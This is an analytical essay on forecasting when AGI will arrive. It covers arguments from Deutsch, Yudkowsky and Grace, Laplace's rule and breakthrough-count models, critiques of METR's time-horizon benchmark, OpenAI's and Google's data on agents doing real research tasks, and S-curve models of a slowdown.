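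Deutsch's usual example is energy. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he points out that nobody in 1900 would have considered uranium as a source of electricity for 2000, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. He told Walker that even a forecaster who knew nuclear power was coming would have gone wrong. They might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it.

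The example shows that a forecaster in 1900 would have been wrong about where the electricity came from, but they might still have been right about how much there would be. The amount is what corresponds to a score on a chart of AI progress.

Deutsch accepts probabilities that come from a good explanation, such as the chance that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth. He also praises a book from around 1970 whose author argued that the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984. He says the prediction was only five years off and succeeded because the author explained why the Soviet system could not last. But this forecast gave a date, and it was about a society that new knowledge was constantly changing. If an explanation can justify a rough date in that case, Deutsch's real disagreement with AI forecasters is about whether anyone can explain the pace of AI progress.

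Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This is a reason to expect similar gains as long as developers keep spending money and effort on finding them. But we can't use these gains to estimate the odds of finding a single missing idea of the kind Deutsch has in mind, because researchers could make thousands of small improvements without coming across it.

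### Fifty years away

The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the practical objection in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He was replying to people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was near before working on its safety.

The title refers to a psychology experiment from 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Three-quarters of those who were alone reacted. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did, and only 10% of students reacted when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish more than wasting their time. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that no event will do the same for AGI.

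Yudkowsky's historical claim matters more for forecasting. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he writes that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists closest to them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in December 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and in December 1942 he ran the first one. There were signs that both were close, but Yudkowsky argues that the signs are clear only in hindsight.

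Two cases don't show how often this happens. One MetaFilter reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky does not deny that people also predict fifty years when a technology is that distant. He argues that an expert's prediction of fifty years gives little information about whether the technology is near or far.

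Fermi's estimate may not have been a mistake, since one in ten events that a good forecaster considers 10% likely should happen. Wright's estimate was worse. If success had been equally likely every year, with an average wait of fifty years, the chance of flying within two years would have been about 4%.

A commenter on the essay explained why an event can look distant until it happens. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a one, which takes 20 rolls on average. Just before the successful roll, a sensible forecaster still expects to need 20 more and has no way to know otherwise. So Yudkowsky could be right that AGI will come without warning. But the forecaster can still give the correct odds for the die, which are 5% for the next roll and about 40% for the next ten.

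According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people have often proposed events that would serve as an alarm, including AI beating people at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has since done all of these, and none led to wide agreement that AGI was imminent. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction, though it may also mean that the tasks needed less general intelligence than people had assumed.

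Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes, because people who hear one often stay put and look for other evidence of a fire. She thinks people can come to act as evidence builds up and others start to take it seriously, without any single event settling the matter. This is a good reply about how people respond to a risk, but it does not show that the evidence for AGI will build up in time. A chart of AI progress can provide such evidence only if AGI comes from the kind of system on the chart.

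### Arriving from outside the chart

Nearly all the recent systems on METR's chart and in the Epoch Capabilities Index are language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks AGI could come from a different kind of AI. He told Shapira, in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, that he studies "brain-like" AGI, which someone might build by working out how human brains start companies and invent science from scratch. He expects it to involve reinforcement learning, which he describes as a forgotten backwater of AI research that may become much bigger.

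Byrnes is describing agents that learn mainly from rewards, as he thinks people do. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, but they apply it to a model that has first learned from a huge amount of text. The outline of the interview calls the result a "thin layer" of real intelligence.

If he is right, forecasters could accurately predict language models' scores for years and still miss the arrival of AGI. The first brain-like systems might score too low on existing benchmarks for anyone to include them on a chart of leading models. Their later progress could then look like a sudden jump, even if the researchers who built them had seen steady improvement.

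Byrnes's argument relies more on his study of the brain than on evidence that language models are reaching a limit. In the February 2026 interview, he said he was no expert on the models' recent progress and had not yet installed a coding agent. He could still be right about brains, but a forecaster who has seen language models overcome several supposed limits has some reason to doubt that they need replacing.

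Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they define as AI more capable than large organisations of people. One route is a paradigm shift, which could also happen on the way to AGI. Forecasters might not recognise the shift until someone had used the new method to train a much larger system. AlexNet used a training method from the 1980s that most image-recognition researchers had neglected until AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, with more data and faster chips. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text. Many people only became convinced that the same design could do a wide range of tasks after GPT-3 came out in 2020.

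In both cases the idea was public years before most experts saw how important it was, so reading the research literature is not enough to spot the next paradigm. Scaling up gives some warning if it takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. A method that needed much less computing power could go from obscurity to AGI with less notice.

### Treating a breakthrough as a random event

Forecasters can accept all this and still put a number on AGI. The simplest way uses nothing except how long people have tried without success. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician born in 1749, worked out a rule for such cases. If something has not happened in n years, the chance that it will happen in the next m years is

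chance = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The rule assumes no prior knowledge, so it starts by treating every yearly chance of success, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible. Each year without success makes the high values less plausible, and the formula averages over all the values, weighted by how plausible they still are. AI became a field of research at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 10 ÷ 81, or 12%, of getting it in the next ten years.

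This is almost the same calculation as Lindy's law, which Alexander applied to the AI trend, taking seven years of steady progress as a reason to expect several more. In this case, 70 years without AGI are a reason to expect more years without it.

The estimate depends heavily, and about equally, on two choices that the rule does not settle, which are when to start the count and what chance to assume for the first year. Someone who starts at AlexNet, on the grounds that earlier methods had no real chance, counts only 14 years of failure and gets a 40% chance of AGI in the next decade. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 99% chance by now. A more cautious forecaster might have put the first-year chance at 1 in 300. With the same method, 70 years of failure would then bring the estimate for the next decade to 10 ÷ 379, or less than 3%.

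The rule also gives a year in the 1960s, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as a year in the 2020s. If a forecaster counts research instead of years, and the next ten years contain as much research as the past 70 combined, the chance rises to about 50%.

Even then, the forecast does not depend on what AI can do. Laplace's rule gives 12% whether the best model has a time horizon of four minutes or 17 hours. The rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who distrusts every measure of progress, but few people do.

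### Counting the breakthroughs still needed

Another approach is to estimate how many insights AGI still requires and how fast they arrive. The Median Group, a small research organisation, built such a model from a list of past advances in AI. Its forecast depends on the user's guess at what share of the necessary insights researchers already have. If insights arrive at a constant rate and the past 70 years produced half of what AGI needs, the rest will take another 70 years, but if they produced 90%, the rest will take about eight.

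A forecaster can also count only major breakthroughs and treat them as random events. If they arrive at an average rate of r a year, the number expected in t years is r × t, which can be called a. The chance of getting at least k of them in that time is

chance = 1 − e^(−a) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The part after the minus sign is the chance of getting fewer than k breakthroughs. Suppose major breakthroughs happen once every four years on average, so a is 1.25 over five years. If AGI needs one more breakthrough, the chance of getting it in those five years is 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71%. If it needs two, the chance is 1 − e^(−1.25) × 2.25, or 36%.

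| Breakthroughs still needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 36% | 71% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | 46% | 88% |
| 5 | 1% | 11% | 56% |

The chance of AGI within five years depends on how often breakthroughs come, but more on how many are still needed. If one is needed, the chance is 92% when breakthroughs come every two years on average and 46% when they come every eight. At one every four years, the chance falls from 71% if one breakthrough is needed to 1% if five are, and informed people disagree by at least that much about how many are needed.

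Deutsch thought that AGI might need only one more breakthrough. *Second Thoughts* argued in April 2023 that replacing a senior software engineer would take a number of advances as fundamental as the transformer. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT gibi büyük dil modelleriyle AGI'a ulaşılabilir mi?* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the Davos forum in early 2026 that a few more big breakthroughs were needed and put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. His definition of AGI is demanding and includes scientific creativity and continual learning. If "a few" means three and the forecast covers five years, his odds imply a major breakthrough about every 1.9 years, roughly twice the rate in the table. If no more breakthroughs are needed, as people who expect larger versions of present systems to be enough believe, the trend alone gives the date.

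All these numbers come from judgement, and no measure of progress can replace it. A chart shows how much past ideas raised the scores, but it would look the same up to today whether AGI needs one more breakthrough or five. Past data can help more with estimating the rate of breakthroughs, if forecasters agree on what counts as a major one. Even then, the overall rate is too high for forecasting AGI if some breakthroughs contribute nothing to it, and the rate could rise if AI systems begin to find new methods themselves.

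A forecaster who is unsure how many more breakthroughs AGI needs can still give odds by averaging over the possibilities. Someone who considers one, two and five equally likely gets a 36% chance of AGI within five years. This is a legitimate forecast, but it depends heavily on the weights. With a 60% weight on one and 20% on each of the others, the chance is 50%.

The number of breakthroughs thought to be missing does not necessarily fall each time one arrives. Second Thoughts suggests that researchers may notice the next obstacle only when they reach the limits of current methods, for example when a model performs astonishing feats but still cannot write a tightly plotted novel. Suppose a forecaster thought in early 2024 that two breakthroughs were missing and counted reasoning models as one of them. If those models then exposed an obstacle that nobody had noticed, two breakthroughs would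 still be missing, and the chance of AGI within five years would still be 36%.

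## The objection that the measures do not show the distance to AGI

A chart of scores would be a poor guide to AGI if higher scores did not bring AI closer to it, even with new ideas arriving at the usual pace. Critics have made this general objection since the 1960s. Since 2025 they have also examined METR's task list and compared METR's time horizons with AI's performance on real work.

### The monkey and the Moon

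The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the phrase "first-step fallacy" for the belief that limited early success shows a project will succeed. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, used the phrase in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He wrote that AI researchers had always pictured themselves moving along a continuum with AI at the far end, so they counted any improvement to a program, however trivial, as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon.

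Around 1970, for example, a program called SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange toy blocks in a simulated world. Researchers hoped to enlarge such worlds step by step until they covered everyday life, but the methods failed outside the simulations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she lists is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She notes that people greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps toward something general, and she thinks the unexpected obstacle each time was common sense.

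The comparison with the monkey combines two objections. The first is that present methods have a ceiling, as tree-climbing does. Height is still a fair measure here, because a monkey in a tree is a few metres nearer the Moon. People have got past such ceilings. The first hydrogen balloon to carry passengers reached about 3,000 metres in 1783, and by 1935 the balloon record was about 22,000 metres. Extending that trend would have put people at the Moon more than 700 years after 1935, but astronauts orbited it in 1968, in a rocket. The first objection is therefore about breakthroughs, and a trend forecast can be too late if one arrives as well as too early if a necessary one does not. The second objection is that a benchmark score, unlike height, may rise while the distance to AGI stays the same.

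The objection applies less to language models than to SHRDLU, which could only talk about blocks. Language models have improved on dozens of different tests together, and Ho and colleagues could describe the scores on 38 benchmarks fairly well with one number per model. That is some evidence for a continuum, though only among tasks that somebody could write down and score.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

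François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave a more precise reason for doubting scores in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has seen before. Suppose two systems master the same task and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, the first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure, although their scores are equal. Chollet defines these quantities through the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the formula defines intelligence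 but can't be used to test systems for it.

With enough practice material or built-in human knowledge, a system can therefore reach almost any score without becoming better at learning. A benchmark trend could rise every year because developers spend more on practice, even if the ability Chollet cares about, learning new skills efficiently, does not improve. He designed a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to make it harder to raise scores this way, and reasoning models later did far better on them than earlier language models had.

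If AGI is defined by economic value, a system trained in the skills for every job would qualify, however inefficiently it had learned them. Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it would then matter only if a lot of work required skills that developers could not train into a system in advance.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that most jobs consist of such work. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that taught models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who took the billions spent on expert-written questions and answers as a sign that models still lacked the core of learning that an AGI would need. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people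 do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

His example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed that employees are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of the job, the way their particular lab does it. He says an ordinary job involves a hundred such tasks a day, and that they change from one day to the next.

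Patel considered the reply that teaching a model to use a browser once is more efficient than having each copy learn separately. He accepted this for common tools but thought people underrated how much of a job is specific to one company. A stronger reply seems to be that a company that expects its models to learn on the job in three years still wants something to sell this year, so its spending on practice environments is weak evidence of what it expects later.

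He also used spending on AI as a measure of its ability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he reasoned that employers would spend trillions on AI if it could do their work. Since they were spending far less, he inferred that the models lacked the ability, and he dismissed the usual explanation that businesses adopt technology slowly. In December 2025 he expected AGI, which he defined roughly as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within "the next decade or two". He expected good progress on learning from experience by 2030, but thought people would then notice that something else was missing.

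By November 2026 he had become much more confident about the near future. The Long Game, a podcast he appeared on that month, quotes his prediction that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". This is hard to reconcile with what he had earlier expected for 2030. The argument about on-the-job learning was always a weak basis for predicting dates, because it identified a missing ability but not how long that ability would take to develop, or whether enough ready-made skills could make up for it. People can still use it to explain why a model with very high scores is less useful than the scores suggest.

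### Fourteen tasks

Shashwat Goel criticized METR's chart in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), pointing out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours and that METR's collection at the time had only 14 tasks of that length.

With so few tasks, odd results are likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published its study in March 2025, succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, give or take 15 points. But METR put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. Goel suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous. If so, the horizon partly reflected a safety policy.

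The topics of the tasks are public, so a company could raise its horizon by training on similar problems, and one or two extra successes would make a visible difference. Companies were already training hard on cybersecurity and machine learning for their own reasons, and Goel worries that the chart measures exactly that work. He does not accuse any of them of deliberately training to raise their horizons.

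Goel also suspected that the S-shaped curve METR fits to each model's results produces the exponential trend almost automatically. The replies to this are convincing. A METR employee fitted a different curve and still found exponential growth. A reader estimated success near each task length separately, without assuming any overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The employee explained that the trend is exponential because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' average scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate.

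Another commenter concluded from this that the data cannot establish whether models became three times as capable or 14% better between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The average score on METR's tasks rose from 66% for o3 to 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's method converts that nine-point gain into a threefold increase in time horizon. Both descriptions are correct, and how much more capable the models became depends on how valuable it is to be able to do the extra tasks.

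METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, but models soon reached the top of the new one too. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a list of limitations METR published that month, one of the study's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the last one's.

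The 80% horizon is an even weaker measure. The Decoder noted that it was only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models. METR's author explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so improvement on very long tasks flattens the whole curve and can lower a model's 80% horizon even if the model has not become worse at anything. He describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought. To measure 99% reliability, which some work requires, METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no faulty ones.

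### Tasks with a known answer

METR's tasks also differ from most work because they are self-contained and a program can usually grade them. Lee observes that in a workplace it is often unclear what needs doing, that the goal may change halfway through, and that people can disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this difference. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts, they listed 16 "messiness" factors that separate their tasks from hard real-world ones and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. None of the early-2025 models they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and even those tasks were not very messy. Success rates rose at a similar pace in both halves, which suggests that messiness lowers models' success rates without slowing their improvement.

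There is also reason to expect the line to flatten. METR's author points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and developers train their models extensively on such exercises. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' ability, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own exercises, which is hard. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), Adam Scholl calls the result "benchmark bias". He adds that problems with a known test for success tend to be easier, because people know the exact test only when they are already close to understanding the problem. He allows for exceptions, including some famous problems in mathematics.

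Some of the tasks that METR added in November 2026 require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are currently weak at the kind of work that AI research needs. They come from one round of testing, so they don't yet show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

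Time horizons vary even more across other kinds of work. A METR author reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although higher-paying jobs presumably take longer. The METR author says he still doesn't know why.

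### Hours as a unit of difficulty

Scholl has a more basic doubt about using time to measure difficulty, and he likens METR's forecasts to predicting a Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether it makes sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need a lot of digging, calculation, persuasion or insight, and he sees no reason why hours should be a common measure for all of these.

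Marcus makes a similar point in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He thinks someone could put together two reasonable sets of questions, one taking people 30 seconds per question on average and the other 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would get half of each set right. Its time horizon would then vary 40-fold depending on who chose the questions.

The usual reply is that a measure can be useful even if nobody has derived it from first principles. One reader compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the regular relationship between a language model's size and how well it predicts text, which were not derived that way either. Scholl accepts that odd measures sometimes work. For instance, scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns, correlate with many other mental abilities. But psychologists could check this by testing the same people on those abilities. Nobody can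 yet check METR's horizons against AGI, so the evidence for them has to come from more ordinary work. One commenter concluded that this evidence slightly favours exponential growth in many fields, with doubling times of less than ten months, but gives almost no information about how long the horizon is in a field that METR has not tested.

METR's author largely agrees about long horizons. Most projects that last months involve other people, but none of METR's tasks do. If a model had a three-year horizon, the tasks could not show whether it could replace an employee who has a manager's help or one who works alone. The author stands by the slope of the long-run trend and the date on which it reaches a horizon of one working month. Both claims are about the kind of task METR uses, and extending them to other work would require data from real workplaces.

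### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presented the first such data in September. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents would have taken a person, and to assess whether the agent had succeeded. Sessions with uncertain outcomes were left out. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

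In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same title, giving the rates at which agents completed work on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

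In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' figures to calculate a time horizon on real work. At 80% success, he gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He then estimated the 80% horizon that benchmark trends would predict. On METR's tasks, a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of that horizon. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons on real work. The prediction from the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very fast progress from 2025, was more than 100 times too long.

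Naam raised OpenAI's figure before making the comparison because some failures do not reflect an agent's ability. Researchers sometimes give the agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and sometimes its tools break. If 15% of tasks were impossible for such reasons, for example, a measured success rate of 46% would mean 54% on the rest. The adjustment narrows the gap, and he says the uncertainty about its size does not change his overall conclusions much.

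OpenAI's headline results allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve through the October success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out his adjustment and extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of several minutes. But it shows that a figure of this size is plausible. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved while some parts become automated. That is consistent with a short horizon, but also with one of an hour or two.

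### What the comparison leaves open

Some of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and according to Naam, METR estimated that an expert could be up to ten times faster. He adds that AI 2027 had also warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long a task would take an OpenAI researcher, the same work would count as shorter there than in METR's collection. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 10 leaves a gap of about 3.3-fold. The tenfold difference still matters to anyone who wants to replace the expert, but a forecaster who had already allowed for it has no reason to move the date again.

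The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. Naam puts the longest 80% horizon on METR's own chart at four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He predicts nine hours by extending the relationship between time horizons and the capability index to stronger models, beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements. The size of the gap also depends somewhat on his choice of 80% success. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, the gap at 50% is 14- to 18-fold, about half as large as at 80%.

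Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. In the same September report, OpenAI said that it had built an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person who checks the work and steps in can get a lot out of an agent that fails half the time. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These researchers work for the company that makes the agents and do not pay the list price. But Patel judged usefulness by what people would spend, and by that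 test agents look much more useful for AI research inside OpenAI than in the economy as a whole.

### A constant gap and a growing one

If the gap stays at 33-fold, it delays every date by the same amount. Since log₂(33) is 5.04, real work is about five doublings behind the benchmarks. That is 21 months if horizons double every 129 days, as METR's fit since 2023 suggests, or 35 months if they double every seven months. Google's 41-fold gap would add only another third of a doubling. Kwa and colleagues had already made a similar argument, that their conclusion would hold despite a tenfold error in the absolute measurements. Naam accepts the arithmetic and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings.

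He therefore puts more weight on his claim that the gap is growing. He finds that, at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. To show how much this difference matters, the table starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 and gives the date at which the 80% horizon on real work would reach a working month of 167 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. The last column assumes that the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 129 days.

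| Doubling time on real work | Horizon reaches a working month | Gap in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 129 days | early 2030 | 33-fold |
| 7 months | early 2032 | about 160-fold |
| 12 months | early 2036 | about 420-fold |
| 19 months | mid-2041 | about 700-fold |

Starting from the benchmark estimate of nine hours, progress at the fastest rate would reach the same target in only about 18 months, in spring 2028. A forecaster can correct for a constant gap by keeping the benchmark trend and shifting the date. If the gap is growing, the trend has the wrong slope for forecasting the target, and a longer or more precise series of benchmark scores would not fix that.

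The last row was chosen for a reason. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's March success rates, as was done for October, gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. From March to October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's recent rate, but the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would take about 19 months to double it. So OpenAI's data may support the trend forecasters at the 50% success rate and Naam at the 80% rate.

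But the slower rate is sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and its doubling time about six months. A slightly worse result on long tasks would have made the agents look better on short ones, which is the flaw in 80% horizons that METR's author described. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would be much stronger evidence than any curve fitted to longer tasks.

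Researchers also change which tasks they delegate. As they trust agents more, they may delegate harder tasks of every length, which lowers the success rate and hides progress. They may also learn what agents do well and delegate more of that, which raises the rate even if the models have not improved. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that such changes could explain part of the rise since March.

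The way models are trained gives Naam's claim some support in principle. If developers improve models mainly on tasks that a program can grade, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on other work could widen each year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged a related problem in its study of Anthropic, where the index of progress covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. However, success rates on METR's messier tasks rose about as fast as on its tidier ones, at least up to early 2025.

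### Data that would settle it

A company could settle most of this by taking a random sample of a few hundred real tasks, including ambiguous ones, and running every later model on the same sample, so that researchers' changing habits would not affect the result. People who know the work would grade the output without knowing which model produced it, and would record each time a person had to step in. The company would also time both an employee who knows the project and an outsider of the kind METR hires on each task, so that differences in how long people take would not be mistaken for differences in ability.

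Later models may train on the solutions to an old sample, because the company's own code soon contains them. Drawing a new sample every few months and running the older models on it too would show how much harder or easier the new tasks were. Running the same models on METR's tasks would then make it possible to compare the two sets of results.

A year of such data would probably be enough to detect a large difference in slope. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real ones every twelve, the ratio between them quadruples in a year. METR's individual estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, but much of that error cancels when different models attempt the same tasks. A smaller difference, such as five months against seven, would increase the ratio by only about 60% in a year and would be easy to miss. So far only OpenAI has published a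 series over time. Google's figures cover a single period, and Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detail than either.

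## The objection that the rate of progress will change

Even if time horizons measured the distance to AGI perfectly, their trend would continue only if new ideas kept coming at the same rate. Some critics expect ideas to run out, in which case AGI would arrive later than the trend suggests. Others expect AI systems to find ideas faster than people can, in which case it would arrive sooner.

### A product of S-curves

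*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a slowdown. The researchers fitted a single S-curve, on which growth slows after a turning point, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had put any turning point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it came on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

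Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two groups measure errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizon itself. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is then 18 minutes, while a tenfold error on GPT-2, which managed tasks of a few seconds, is less than a minute. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve. Measured in minutes, the S-curve's typical error was about 5 and the typical error of METR's exponential was about 18, though Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair.

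Their main proposal splits capability into two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning training, and "reasoning" is the quality of that training. γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The two are multiplied because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. Each follows its own S-curve over time. Ge and colleagues estimate that base models reached their turning point, after which growth slows, on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning model came out, and that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, capability kept growing because reasoning began to improve quickly just as base models slowed down.

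They also prove a theorem about several technologies whose S-curves multiply in this way, with turning points evenly spaced in time. Before the first turning point, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, it grows more slowly each time another technology flattens. After the last, it levels off, with at most a fourfold gain remaining. If three technologies would each double capability every year on their own, together they multiply it by eight a year at first, by about four once one has flattened, and by about two once a second has, and growth stops after the third flattens. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends so gently that it is easy to mistake for a straight one when there are only a few noisy data points.

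The trend line stays straight only if a new technology arrives whenever progress from an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a prediction that new technologies will keep arriving this way. Trend forecasters can accept that reading, since they make the same assumption. The two sides disagree about what to expect when nobody can name the next technology. Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that there will be one, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

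They acknowledge that their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, that they tested it only on the data they had fitted it to, and that they didn't verify that the effects of the two technologies multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, rather than make a rigorous one of their own.

### What later models did to the curves

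An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. The leading models of June 2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the single curve must level off at about four. METR estimates 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 but was not among the 15 models. Its estimate is 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month as the paper, and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, in April. METR warns that measurements at this length are noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter fasterplease. But even the bottom of METR's interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is about twice the ceiling, so the single curve is wrong as a description of METR's tasks.

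The two-part model has held up slightly better. It stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026, when a horizon that doubles every seven months from one hour in March 2025 reaches about five hours. By then, base models are well past their turning point and reasoning has just reached its own. By a rough calculation, this leaves room for one more doubling, to about ten hours. METR's best estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both above ten hours, but the intervals around them extend below that.

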